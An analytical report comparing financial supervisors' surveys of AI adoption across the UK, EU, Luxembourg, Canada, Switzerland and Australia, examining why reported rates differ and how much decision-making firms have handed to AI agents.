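Most use cases listed under natural language processing, which is software that handles human language, also appeared under generative AI. BCL and CSSF think firms had trouble telling the two apart. Less than two years after its first commercial tools came out, generative AI had more systems than machine learning, even counting only those in production.

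The most common tasks also changed. In 2021–22 they were detecting money laundering and fraud (18%) and process automation (15%), followed by marketing, customer insights and cyber security at 8% each. By 2024 they were searching or summarising information (43%), process automation (30%), chatbots (27%), text generation (27%) and translation (19%).

These percentages are not comparable across the two reviews. In 2024 firms could put one use case in several categories, so the top five add up to 146%. The 2024 questionnaire also had new categories. In 2021–22 there was no heading for chatbots, so firms entered them under "other".

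Fraud detection therefore fell from the top of the list mostly because other uses grew. Firms reported about 28 use cases for fraud and money laundering in 2021–22 and 29 in 2024. Of those 29, 26 used machine learning and only two used generative AI. The 2024 count also includes fund managers and investment firms, so the number at banks and payment firms may have fallen slightly. Firms across Luxembourg reported about half a dozen use cases for credit scoring, the use that most concerns the ECB.

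Firms in Luxembourg did not deepen their use of AI as UK firms did. Banks, payment and e-money institutions reported 158 use cases in 2021–22 and 178 in 2024, a rise of 13%. The average among firms with any use cases fell from about 3.8 to 2.9, partly because the 2024 figure includes firms that were only experimenting, and a firm trying out one chatbot lowers the average. Even so, the typical UK respondent reported nine use cases that year. Growth in Luxembourg since 2022 has come mainly from more firms having at least one use case. Of the 402 use cases, 92% were for internal use only.

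### Why more than 90% and 28% can both be right

Luxembourg's rate is lower than the ECB's partly because it includes fund managers and investment firms. Leaving out those firms and payment firms raises it from 28% to 38%, but Luxembourg's banks are still more than 50 percentage points below the ECB's rate.

The ECB supervises large banks as whole groups, so a group normally counts once however many subsidiaries it has. Luxembourg's questionnaire went to individual firms, many of them branches or subsidiaries of foreign groups. Suppose a French banking group has nine foreign subsidiaries, one of them in Luxembourg. Head office runs a fraud model, and two of the subsidiaries use it. A count of groups would show one AI user out of one, while a count of separate firms would show three out of ten, and the Luxembourg subsidiary may well be among the seven that don't use it.

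BCL and CSSF found good evidence for this pattern. In 2024, 46% of respondents had handed their whole IT function to their group, and 46% said that investment in AI or distributed ledgers (the technology behind crypto-assets) took place only at group level. Another 4% invested only in Luxembourg. In the 2021–22 review, 14% of respondents did not use AI and explained that their group ran their digital strategy. Giving a reason was optional, so the true share may be higher. If these firms had answered for their groups, and all those groups had used AI, the 2021–22 adoption rate would have been 44% instead of 30%.

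The size of firms in Luxembourg also matters. More than half of the 2024 respondents had 20 employees or fewer, though most of these were fund managers and investment firms. Of the 103 banks, only 15 had an IT team of more than 50 people in Luxembourg. Few of these firms resemble the institutions that file the ECB's return, and adoption also rises with size in the UK figures.

The figures also depend on what counts as using AI. Machado referred to use "in some form" and Buch to AI tools, while firms in Luxembourg were asked for concrete use cases. In the 2024 review, 64% of Luxembourg firms also said they allowed some or all of their staff to use public tools such as ChatGPT. Since 50% of firms said they had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months, at least 14% must have allowed staff to use these tools while reporting no AI use. If allowing staff to use chatbots counted as using AI, Luxembourg's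 2024 rate would have been at least 64%.

Banks were stricter than other firms, with 54% blocking access altogether, so this broader definition would raise their rate by less. The effect could easily differ at the large banks in the ECB's return, which can afford to license their own assistants instead of relying on public ones.

Luxembourg's 28% in 2024 was roughly double that year's EU-wide rate of about 13.5%. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 points from 2024. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an article in the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, also cites these figures but warns that AI surveys are not directly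 comparable because their definitions, populations and questions differ.

The Luxembourg answers are also two years older than the ECB's latest figures. If the odds of a firm using AI had kept rising at the same pace after the 2024 review, a little over half of Luxembourg's banks and payment firms would have been using it by the summer of 2026. For banks alone, a more generous estimate is 59%, which assumes that every bank experimenting with AI in 2024 went on to adopt it. Both estimates are at least 30 percentage points below the ECB's figure, so the age of the data explains less of the gap than the difference between groups and local firms and the difference in what counts as use.

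## Do supervisors in other countries and sectors report the same pace?

Canada's financial supervisors have adoption figures for two dates, and AI use there grew at almost the same yearly pace as in Luxembourg. Large European banks took up generative AI much faster. Most other supervisors have run only one survey, which is usually enough to measure the level of adoption but not its pace, though Australia's securities regulator collected enough detail in a single survey to work out the pace too.

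### Canada

In December 2023 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent those institutions a voluntary questionnaire. About 50% of institutions used AI in 2023, up from about 30% in 2019, according to OSFI and FCAC's *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*. In odds, that is a move from 0.43 users for each non-user to one, or a factor of 2.3 in four years. The same calculation gives a yearly pace for the UK and Luxembourg:

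| Survey | Adoption rate | Years, roughly | Growth in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2019 to 2024 | 67% to 75% | 5 | 8% |
| UK, 2019 to 2026 | 67% to 86% | 7 | 17% |
| UK, 2022 to 2026 | 58% to 86% | 4 | 45% |
| Luxembourg banks and payment firms, 2021–22 to 2024 | 30% to 43% | 2.6 | 23% |
| Canada, 2019 to 2023 | 30% to 50% | 4 | 24% |

The UK's place in the ranking depends on the starting year, because its 2022 rate was so low. From 2019 to 2024, the period closest to Canada's, the UK was much slower. But the Bank of England had deliberately added some advanced small firms to its 2019 sample, which raised the starting point and reduced the measured growth.

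The agreement between Canada and Luxembourg is partly coincidence. The Canadian figures are round numbers, and if the first survey took place early in 2019, the two surveys are nearly five years apart and the yearly pace is about 19%. The range of tools counted as AI also widened. Contant (2024) reported that OSFI wanted institutions to include the use of ChatGPT and AI built into general software, such as Microsoft's tools. ChatGPT and most AI office assistants did not exist in 2019, so some of the 20-point rise probably comes from staff using new general-purpose tools.

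With a definition that broad, 50% is rather low for the end of 2023. In Luxembourg, 64% of firms let at least some staff use public AI tools six months later. Either many Canadian institutions blocked such tools, or respondents did not count them.

The source of the 2019 figure is also unclear. OSFI and FCAC refer to an earlier survey in 2019, but they attribute the whole series to the 2023 questionnaire. If institutions were asked in 2023 to recall their 2019 use, both figures come from the same institutions. The sample would then not have changed, but the 2019 figure would depend on their memory.

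A newer Canadian figure looks like a huge acceleration. Nearly all of the 54 respondents in the Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey highlights 2026* (2026) reported using AI. They answered between 23 February and 13 March 2026. A rise from 50% to, say, 95% in a little over two years would multiply the odds of using AI by 19.

But the two surveys have little in common. The central bank asks senior risk managers across the financial sector, including pension funds, fund managers and broker-dealers, about threats to financial stability, and it added questions on AI in 2026. Most respondents described their AI use as limited or moderate, and the most common uses were gathering information and supporting internal operations. The figure is decent evidence that non-users had become rare among established Canadian financial organisations by early 2026, but it is not reliable evidence of how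 fast that happened.

### Insurers and banks in the EU

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) has surveyed insurers about AI twice, asking a different question the second time. It launched the first survey in 2023 to follow digitalisation across the whole market (EIOPA, 2024). According to EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), 50% of respondents in non-life insurance used AI, against 24% in life insurance. Non-life insurers sell car, home and similar cover. They process large numbers of claims and update most prices every year, so they have more data to learn from and more chances to use it.

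EIOPA (2025) limited its second survey, launched in May 2025, to generative AI, partly to keep the exercise simple. In February 2026, EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were using generative AI. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, put the share at about 65%. The insurers in the sample account for an estimated 80% of EU insurance premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary of the results by the consultancy iason.

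The two surveys give a minimum for the growth in AI use, although they don't form a series. Insurers that use generative AI are by definition using AI, so at least 65% of the second sample used some kind of AI in 2025. That is at least 15 points above the higher of the two 2023 rates, 50%, and means the odds of using AI grew by at least 36% a year over about two years.

The 65% figure depends on what counts as "using" generative AI. EIOPA also found that most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea worked. If that applies to most of the 65%, fewer than a third of insurers had a generative system in normal operation. If pilots count as use, growth was faster than in Canada or Luxembourg. Without them, it is unclear whether AI use among insurers rose at all, because the second survey left out the older pricing and fraud models.

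The share of insurers with a dedicated AI policy rose from a quarter in 2023 to 49% in the second survey, which does suggest a real change. The samples may differ, and a firm can write a policy without using much AI, but few firms write one without planning to use the technology.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to align supervision across the EU, surveys a panel of banks twice a year. Its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92% as of September 2025, with the other 8% testing or discussing it.

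The EBA's definition of AI helps to explain this. Its *Special topic*, a chapter based on answers from spring 2024, includes regression analysis and decision trees among the AI methods that most banks use. Nearly any bank would count as a user under that definition, because banks were using regression to predict defaults decades before anyone called it AI. The UK survey of 2022 explicitly left out the simplest form of regression.

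Adoption of general-purpose AI, which includes generative AI, shows the pace much more clearly because it started near zero. In the same chapter, the EBA puts the share of banks using it in spring 2024 at both about a third and around 40%. In 2025, 55% of the banks surveyed used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, so at least that share used them somewhere in the bank. Claudia Buch of the ECB said in September 2026 that 85% of the large banks it supervises used generative AI.

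$$\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67 \quad\rightarrow\quad \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 1.2 \quad\rightarrow\quad \frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 5.7$$

Starting from the higher 2024 figure, the odds rose at least 8.5-fold in two and a half years or less, so they more than doubled each year on average. The general surveys in the table show a much slower pace, 8% to 45% a year. The three figures come from different groups of banks and the categories do not match exactly, but these differences would have to be enormous to account for the gap.

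In March 2026, 85 banks answered the EBA's latest *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026). The EBA asked which AI techniques each bank used for each task, who had developed them and where they ran. Those questions are more useful than whether a bank uses AI, since nearly every bank now does.

EBA and ECB percentages are harder to compare because the EBA's list of participants includes some banking groups alongside their subsidiaries. Sweden's SEB appears once as a group and twice through Baltic subsidiaries, and Austria's Erste Group appears alongside its Czech, Slovak and Romanian banks. One fraud model rolled out across Erste could add four users to the EBA's count but only one to the ECB's.

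### Measuring speed from a single survey

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, reviewed 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. Its report, *Beware the gap* (2024), covers 624 AI use cases that these firms were using or developing in December 2023. Of the 23 firms, 21 (91%) had at least one use case, but that share is a very poor guide to adoption across the industry because ASIC chose firms that it thought likely to use AI. ASIC warned that the sample was not representative.

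However, the firms also gave the year in which each use case went live. Suppose a firm has ten systems and launched five of them in the past two years. It had five systems two years ago, unless it has switched some off since, so its total has doubled. If $a$ is the share of live systems that are less than two years old, and firms retire nothing, the yearly growth rate $g$ is:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-a}} - 1$$

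ASIC's headline figure, that 57% of use cases were less than two years old or still in development, is not quite the $a$ in this formula. It includes systems that had not gone live, which belong to future growth. ASIC's data on launch years allow a cleaner calculation. They cover 555 use cases with a known date and technique, of which 122 were in development and 433 were live. Adding up the launches year by year gives the number of today's systems that already existed at each date:

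| Year | Launched that year | Of which generative | Running total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23 | 0 | 107 | 27% |
| 2019 | 17 | 0 | 124 | 16% |
| 2020 | 45 | 1 | 169 | 36% |
| 2021 | 42 | 1 | 211 | 25% |
| 2022 | 86 | 2 | 297 | 41% |
| 2023 | 136 | 18 | 433 | 46% |

The number of live use cases roughly doubled in the two years to December 2023. Of the 433 live at that point, 222 (51%) were less than two years old, which is growth of 43% a year under the formula.

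ASIC described adoption as accelerating rapidly, but generative AI accounts for all of the speed-up between 2022 and 2023. Without it, the total grew by 40% in both years, from 209 to 293 to 411. The number of launches rose steeply, as it does under steady percentage growth. Growth had stepped up in 2022, from an average of about 26% over the previous four years.

Unlike a comparison of two surveys, this method takes every figure from the same 23 firms, so growth can't come from a change in who answered, which is the main doubt about the UK series. But ASIC notes that its data exclude any model that a firm had decommissioned before the review, and each missing model makes the earlier counts too low.

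The size of this error depends on how quickly firms retire models. If they retire a fraction $r$ of them each year, the true growth for 2023 is:

$$\frac{433}{297}\,(1-r) - 1$$

If firms retire 10% of their models a year, growth falls from 46% to 31%. At 20% it falls to 17%, and at about 31% it disappears, because new models would only replace retired ones. Nobody has published the retirement rate for these firms. About 10% seems reasonable for credit and fraud models that a bank keeps for years, but firms probably retire pilots much sooner.

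A constant retirement rate cannot produce a false acceleration, though, because it reduces every year's growth factor by the same proportion. The fastest years in the table would still be 2022 and 2023 unless firms had switched off an unusually large share of their models in the last two years.

The launch dates are imperfect because some firms gave the date of a model's latest update instead. ASIC used the earlier date when it had a choice, but a ten-year-old credit model would still look new if the firm gave only the date of a recent update. Some larger firms also entered several use cases on one line.

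Three of the 23 firms had more than 100 use cases each, so together they accounted for at least 303 of the 624, or nearly half. Eleven had fewer than six. The growth of about 40% a year therefore came mostly from a few heavy users, and a typical Australian lender may have added one system or none.

ASIC also left out back-office functions, trading, and models that firms use to comply with other regulators' laws. Financial firms use generative AI mostly for internal work, as in nearly all the use cases in Luxembourg, so a review that covered all uses would probably have found many more new systems.

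Australia's other supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a selected group of the largest ones. APRA (2026) reported that all of them were adopting AI and that firms were moving from internal productivity tools to customer-facing applications. It gave no count of systems, so its report can't be used to check ASIC's growth rate.

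The number of systems in development is another rough indicator of speed. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) surveyed around 400 licensed institutions between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Around half used AI or had first applications in development, and these institutions had on average about five applications in use and nine in development (FINMA, 2025). ASIC's firms had only one use case in development for every four in use.

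On the Swiss figures, a firm that launched all nine projects would go from 5 systems to 14. The growth rate would depend on how long projects take and how many fail. If all nine launched within a year, the total would grow by 180%. If half failed and the rest took two years, it would grow from 5 to 9.5, which is about 38% a year and close to the Australian result. The ages of live systems are better evidence of the pace, because they cover only projects that launched.

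The gap between the Swiss and Australian ratios is still large. Part of it comes from timing, since firms had another year to adopt generative AI between the two surveys, and 91% of the Swiss institutions using AI used generative tools. FINMA also counted internal applications such as text generation and process improvement, which are easy to start and abandon.

### The surveys side by side

Almost all the evidence comes from the financial sector. Every survey in the table below was run by a financial supervisor or a central bank, and regulated firms in health care or energy could be adopting AI at a different pace.

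| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What counted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | No dates given | 118 firms, mostly banks and insurers; voluntary | AI in use | 75% |
| UK, 2026 | Closed 31 July 2026 | 196 firms; voluntary | AI in use, with generative and agentic AI named | 86% |
| ECB | Speech of September 2026 | Large euro area banks (110 in the 2024 return); compulsory | AI tools | More than 90% |
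| Luxembourg | June to August 2024 | 461 firms, mostly fund managers and investment firms; compulsory | A use case live or in development | 28% (banks 38%) |
| EBA, banks | Published September 2025 | EU banks | AI, broadly defined | 92% |
| EIOPA, all AI | Launched 2023 | EU insurers | AI of any kind | Non-life 50%, life 24% |
| EIOPA, generative AI | Launched May 2025 | 347 insurers in 25 countries | Generative AI, including proofs of concept | About 65% |
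| FINMA | November 2024 to January 2025 | Around 400 Swiss institutions | AI in use or in development | Around 50% |
| OSFI and FCAC | From December 2023 | Canadian banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions; voluntary | AI, including AI built into bought software | About 50% |
| Bank of Canada | February to March 2026 | 54 senior risk managers | AI use to any extent | Nearly all |
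| ASIC | December 2023 | 23 Australian firms chosen as likely users | AI affecting consumers, live or in development | 21 of 23 |
| APRA | Late 2025 | Selected large Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Actively adopting AI | All |

The ECB and EBA rows are the easiest to compare. Both cover mostly large banks and any kind of AI, and both figures are just over 90%. Many banks answer to both authorities, so the figures agree partly because the samples overlap.

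Luxembourg and Switzerland can also be fairly compared, because both supervisors counted systems in development and collected their answers within about six months of each other. Much of the gap between Luxembourg's 28% and Switzerland's 50% comes from the mix of sectors. Fund managers and investment firms made up 72% of Luxembourg's respondents, whereas 175 of the 187 Swiss institutions using AI were banks, securities firms, insurers or insurance intermediaries. Among Luxembourg's banks alone, the figure was 38%. Ownership may explain the rest of the gap, since Swiss banks are more often the head office than a local branch of a foreign group.

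The UK rate for 2024 is higher than the rates other countries found around the same time. Canada and Switzerland both found about 50%, and the Swiss figure includes systems in development. If AI users had been three times as likely as non-users to answer the UK survey, the true UK rate would also have been 50%. Uneven response may therefore explain the gap, but Canada's survey was voluntary too, so its rate may also be too high. Differences in sector mix could explain part of the gap as well. The UK rate for 2026 has no good comparison, because the only other survey of a mixed group of firms that year is the Bank of Canada's, with 54 respondents and no exact percentage.

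The choice of sample can greatly change the reported adoption rate among insurers. In the UK, 95% of the insurers that answered a survey in 2024 used AI. A year or so earlier, the EU-wide figures were 50% for non-life insurers and 24% for life insurers. British insurers are unlikely to have been that far ahead of the rest of Europe, and the UK figure comes from only 19 insurers that chose to reply.

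Firm size seems to be the main reason the rows differ. In 2024, 94% of the international banks in the UK survey used AI, against 38% of banks in Luxembourg. Differences in definition and in who chose to reply account for some of that gap, but every survey since 2025 that covered only large institutions has found that about 90% or more use AI, whatever the country.

Sector makes the next largest difference. Adoption differed by 26 percentage points between non-life and life insurers in a single survey, and in Luxembourg it was 23 points higher among banks than among investment firms. Date matters less over the few years these surveys cover. In Canada and Luxembourg, adoption rose by no more than about 20 points between surveys. Generative AI is the exception, as its use spread from a minority of large European banks to most of them in two years.

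## How much decision-making have firms handed to AI systems?

Nearly every large financial firm now uses AI, but adoption figures count a bank whose model blocks card payments the same as one whose staff use AI to summarise emails. Supervisors also have to ask who makes the decision, as the UK regulators did in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making, and in 2026, 2% of firms had a broadly autonomous agent. Because the first figure counts use cases and the second counts firms, the matching percentages are not evidence that nothing changed.

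The 2% also understates how much AI was deciding in 2024. In probably three out of ten use cases, the system was already making its decision without a person intervening.

### What firms reported in 2024

The Bank of England and the FCA found that 55% of all AI use cases in 2024 involved some automated decision-making. They described "24% of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that a person still handled critical or ambiguous decisions. Automation with dynamic models, which keep updating as new data comes in, made up 2% of use cases, and fully autonomous decision-making made up another 2%.

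Read literally, "of those" means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. But the regulators may have meant 24% of all use cases and worded it loosely. The two readings give quite different pictures:

| Share of all use cases | If 24% is a share of the 55% | If 24% is a share of all use cases |
|---|---|---|
| No automated decision-making | 45% | 45% |
| Semi-autonomous | 13% | 24% |
| Automated, dynamic models | 2% | 2% |
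| Fully autonomous | 2% | 2% |
| Automated, in no named category | 38% | 27% |
| Semi-autonomous compared with all other automated | 24 to 76 | 44 to 56 |

Three weeks before the regulators published the survey, the Bank's deputy governor previewed it in a speech, *Engaging with the machine* (Breeden, 2024). She gave the same 55% and said it split "roughly 50:50" between semi-autonomous decisions, where a person intervenes at some point, and completely automatic ones. That description fits a split of 44 to 56 but not one of 24 to 76.

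The literal reading could still be right if a person also intervened in much of the unnamed 38%. But then the regulators would have named two categories of 2% each and left out a much larger one with human oversight, which seems unlikely. Breeden's preview differed from the final report on AI use in 2022, which she put at 53% and the report put at 58%, but the 2024 figures she quoted match the published ones. The share of semi-autonomous use cases was therefore almost certainly 24%.

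On that reading, the other 31% of use cases were the ones Breeden called completely automatic, about 15 times the share that firms called fully autonomous. The most likely explanation is that a system can make decisions without a person and still have very little freedom. Breeden mentioned that payment systems have long used machine learning to block suspicious payments automatically. Such a model makes only one kind of yes-or-no decision, and people choose what information it uses and how suspicious a payment must be before it is blocked. The category for dynamic models suggests that much of the unnamed 27% consisted of models like this, which stay fixed until somebody retrains them.

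The 2% covers only systems with wide freedom, so it badly understates the share of AI that makes its own decisions. The 31% is a better measure of how often firms had taken the person out of the individual decision.

### What firms reported in 2026

The 2026 questions about autonomy covered AI agents only, and 105 firms answered them. According to DIGIT, 80% of those firms had agents in use and a further 14% planned to introduce them within 12 months. That leaves about six firms with neither agents nor plans for them. The table turns the percentages into numbers of firms, and adds the margin of error that each would have if the 105 were a random sample:

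| Autonomy level | Share of firms | Number of firms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 | 71% to 87% |
| Constrained execution | 46% | 48 | 37% to 55% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 | 15% to 31% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | 0.5% to 7% |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm could report agents at several levels. The share of firms with any agent and the share with decision-support agents are both 80%, so practically every firm with agents used at least one only to advise. The average firm with agents reported nearly two levels.

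Between 46% and 70% of respondents had at least one agent that could act by itself. The published figures don't include the exact share, but it is 46% if every firm with a more autonomous agent also had one doing constrained execution, and 70% (46 + 22 + 2) if no firm appeared at more than one of the upper three levels. Between 10% and 34% of respondents therefore used agents only as advisers.

Nearly half of the firms had an agent doing constrained execution, which makes decisions and carries them out within rules the firm set beforehand. DIGIT took the 2% as a sign of how little firms let the technology make and execute decisions independently, but that is fair only for open-ended independence.

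Much of the disagreement between surveys about agents arises because they define autonomy differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all financial firms, within the UK range of 46% to 70% for agents that can act.

### Two firms out of 105

The published 2% of 105 firms means two firms, because one would round to 1% and three would round to 3%.

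The usual formula for a margin of error breaks down with so few cases. It gives a range from −0.7% to 4.5%, and a negative share of firms is impossible. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative for small counts. With $\hat p = 2/105$, $n = 105$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\approx\; 0.5\% \text{ to } 6.7\%$$

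So the true share could be anywhere from one firm in 200 to one in 15. If it were one in 15, a random sample of 105 firms would still include two or fewer such firms about one time in 40.

Small counts will also make the next survey hard to interpret. If the 2028 edition again has 105 full responses and four firms report broad autonomy, the share will have doubled, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. About ten firms would have to report broad autonomy before chance became an unlikely explanation.

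The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias from firms choosing whether to take part. Firms with no agents had less reason to complete the full questionnaire, and 91 of the 196 respondents did not complete it. If none of those 91 had agents, the share of all respondents with agents would be 43% instead of 80%, and the share with constrained execution 24% instead of 46%. The true figures for the 196 are probably well above those minimums, since most of the 91 must have been using some AI.

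This kind of selection would make the 2% figure for the top level too high. But it could instead be too low, because a firm might hesitate to tell its regulator that it had an agent working with little human involvement.

### Why 2% in 2024 and 2% in 2026 are not a trend

The unit changed from use cases to firms, and one can't be converted into the other. The 2024 report gives the number of use cases per firm in bands, which is enough to work out a minimum total. About nine firms had more than 50 use cases each, about 30 had between 11 and 50, and about 50 had ten or fewer. If every firm were at the bottom of its band, the total would be about 800. Two per cent of use cases were fully autonomous, which makes at least a dozen.

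One firm could have run the whole dozen, or a dozen firms could have run one each. The share of firms in 2024 could therefore have been anything from about 1% to well above 10%, so the 2026 share of 2% could be a rise or a steep fall.

The two measures also cover different systems. The 2024 question covered every kind of AI, including the credit and fraud models that banks have run for years, while the 2026 levels apply only to agents. A fraud model that blocks thousands of payments a day without anyone's approval therefore counted as automated in 2024, but falls outside the 2026 levels unless its owner calls it an agent.

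The wording of the top category also changed. In 2024 it was fully autonomous decision-making, and in 2026 it was agents that can initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement at the time. A model that approves small loans with no human review might qualify as fully autonomous, but it doesn't initiate actions, because it runs only after a customer applies.

Even if the later survey had repeated the 2024 question exactly and found 2% again, the number of fully autonomous systems would have at least doubled, because the total number of systems at least doubled between the two surveys.

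### What a share of firms leaves out

A firm counts once at each level, whether it has one agent there or 50. Counting firms rather than systems matters because ten firms held 43% of all the systems, according to Wraight, or an average of roughly 70 or more each.

Suppose ten firms have ten agents each. In the first year, five firms each let one agent act by itself, making 1,000 decisions a day. After that, the same five firms could each let five more agents act by themselves at the same rate, or the other five firms could each let one agent handle a minor task by itself, making ten decisions a day.

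| | Firms with an acting agent | Agents that act | Decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Next year, if the same firms go further | 50% | 30% | 30,000 |
| Next year, if the other firms make a small start | 100% | 10% | 5,050 |

The share of firms, in the first column, stays the same when the number of decisions rises sixfold and doubles when the number rises by 1%. A supervisor that published only that column would wrongly report no change in the first case and rapid growth in the second. The share of agents is a better measure, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day from one that makes ten.

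No UK survey has published how many decisions AI systems make. Firms could count them for many systems, since banks have to record which payments they block and which loans they decline. The 2024 report also doesn't break down its autonomy categories by materiality, so it doesn't show how many of the fully autonomous 2% of use cases were important.

### How other supervisors grade human involvement

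The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, classifies AI by its role in a decision. AI can support a decision by providing information, augment it by suggesting an answer to the person deciding, or automate it with no person involved. The NAIC applies this distinction separately to each insurance function, such as claims handling or marketing.

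In Luxembourg, the supervisor and the central bank asked in both of their reviews about a human in the loop. That question is simpler than the UK or NAIC scales, since it concerns whether a person is involved and not how much the system does. The scales line up only roughly, as the example of an insurer handling claims for broken windscreens shows:

| What the AI does | UK, 2024 | UK, 2026 (if it is an agent) | NAIC | Human in the loop |
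|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the claim for an employee | Not automated | Decision support | Supports | Yes |
| Recommends paying or refusing | Not automated | Decision support | Augments | Yes |
| Pays any claim under £500 that meets fixed conditions | Automated | Constrained execution | Automates | Only if an override counts |
| Settles claims, but asks for approval of unusual ones | Semi-autonomous | Conditional autonomy | Automates most claims, augments the rest | Yes, for unusual claims |
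| Chooses which old claims to reopen, negotiates and pays | Fully autonomous | Broad autonomy | Automates | Only if an override counts |

The NAIC's categories separate summaries from recommendations, which the UK's levels group together. The distinction is useful because an employee who sees 200 recommendations a day may start to accept them without thinking. But the NAIC's categories are coarser than the UK's at the upper end, where a single category covers both an agent with a £500 limit and an agent that chooses its own work.

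The NAIC asks insurers about each function separately, which makes shifts within a function easier to see. If insurers moved from augmenting to automating in claims while adding dozens of support tools in marketing, the overall share of automated uses could fall, but the share in claims would rise. The UK's 2024 autonomy figures pool all functions, so new IT tools could hide a similar shift in retail banking.

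Answers about whether a human is in the loop are the least sensitive to change. Three, four or all five rows of the table could earn a yes, depending on whether an override counts. An insurer could go from having AI summarise claims to having it settle most of them and give the same answer in both years. In Luxembourg, many systems would also get a yes almost automatically, because nearly all the use cases were internal, and tools that draft or summarise text for employees are designed for a person to use the output. Comparing the two reviews on this point can reveal a wholesale removal of people from decisions, but not a gradual handover to AI.

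### How fast the handover has gone

It is unknown how fast firms have handed decisions to ordinary prediction models. Automatic fraud blocking is many years old, and the 2024 figure of roughly 31% shows only how far this had progressed by then. No earlier or later figure is measured on the same scale.

The evidence on agents is a little better because an earlier statement can be compared with the 2026 survey. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described agentic systems as "not widespread at present" in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It defined them as systems that can act autonomously towards specified goals by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting. An agent that only makes recommendations to an employee hardly fits that definition, so the fair comparison for 2026 is the 46% to 70% of firms that had an agent able to act, not the headline 80%.

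The committee gave no number, so any estimate of the pace depends on what "not widespread" meant. If it meant 20% of firms, which is probably on the high side, the odds that a firm had acting agents would have risen from 0.25 to 0.85 in about 15 months, using the lower figure of 46%. That is a factor of about 2.6 a year. If firms with acting agents were also twice as likely as others to complete the full questionnaire, the factor falls to about 1.5 a year. That is still slightly above the fastest growth that the UK surveys imply for AI use in general, 45% a year between 2022 and 2026.

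That estimate treats every reported agent as deployed. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. If UK firms reported some pilots as deployments, the real pace was slower than estimated. Older rules-based tools relabelled as agents would also inflate the estimate, because they fit most naturally under constrained execution, the level it relies on.

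The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The 2026 figures fit that description but can't confirm it, since they come from a single date. Roughly half as many firms had agents with conditional autonomy as had agents with constrained execution, and only about a tenth as many had agents with broad autonomy as had agents with conditional autonomy. Firms were fairly willing to let an agent act, and to let it work more freely if it had to ask before certain steps, but almost none had dropped that requirement.

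Caution could explain this drop, and so could the technology's age. Most firms can't have had agents for much more than a year, and a sensible firm would start a new agent with tight limits and loosen them as it gained confidence. If firms are doing this, the 23 with conditional autonomy are the most likely to move up, and the share at the top level could rise within a couple of years. If firms always require human approval, that share could stay near 2% while agents take over many more decisions at lower levels of autonomy.

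Firms' plans for the next 12 months suggest caution, at least for the most sensitive tasks, with at most 9% expecting to have agents trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers by the end of that period. But approving every action is a lot of work when an agent takes thousands a day. Breeden told a central banking conference in 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. If she is right, firms will either limit how many actions agents take or stop approving each one. The second choice would appear in the surveys as a move from conditional to broad autonomy.

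## Which decisions are automated, and what does human oversight amount to?

The autonomy levels in the UK surveys combine very different decisions, from blocking a card payment to refusing a mortgage. The ECB's 2025 workshops give the closest look at individual decisions. Of the 13 banks that took part, ten used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from the results, so the workshops are a better guide to how banks arrange a decision than to how common each arrangement is.

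### Lending

In lending, the banks mostly used AI to inform a person who then decided. The exception was small loans to individuals. The ECB writes in its summary that banks "sometimes" automate these decisions and in its detailed findings that they "often" do. It does not give the size of a small loan or the number of banks involved.

Some banks kept people more closely involved in larger applications, riskier cases and more complex products. A simple calculation shows why. Let $c$ be the cost of having a loan officer review an application, $\Delta p$ the extra chance of a bad loan if nobody does, and $L$ the loss from a bad loan. The review is worth paying for when

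$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

If a review costs £20 and skipping it raises the chance of a bad loan by half a percentage point, the review saves money only when a default would cost more than £4,000 (£20/0.005). A £1,000 loan can't lose that much, so the bank saves money by automating the decision. On a mortgage where a default would cost £30,000, the £20 review prevents an expected loss of £150.

If a better model halves the extra risk, the break-even point rises to £8,000 and the bank has a reason to automate larger loans. The bank could still truthfully report that it automates only small retail loans.

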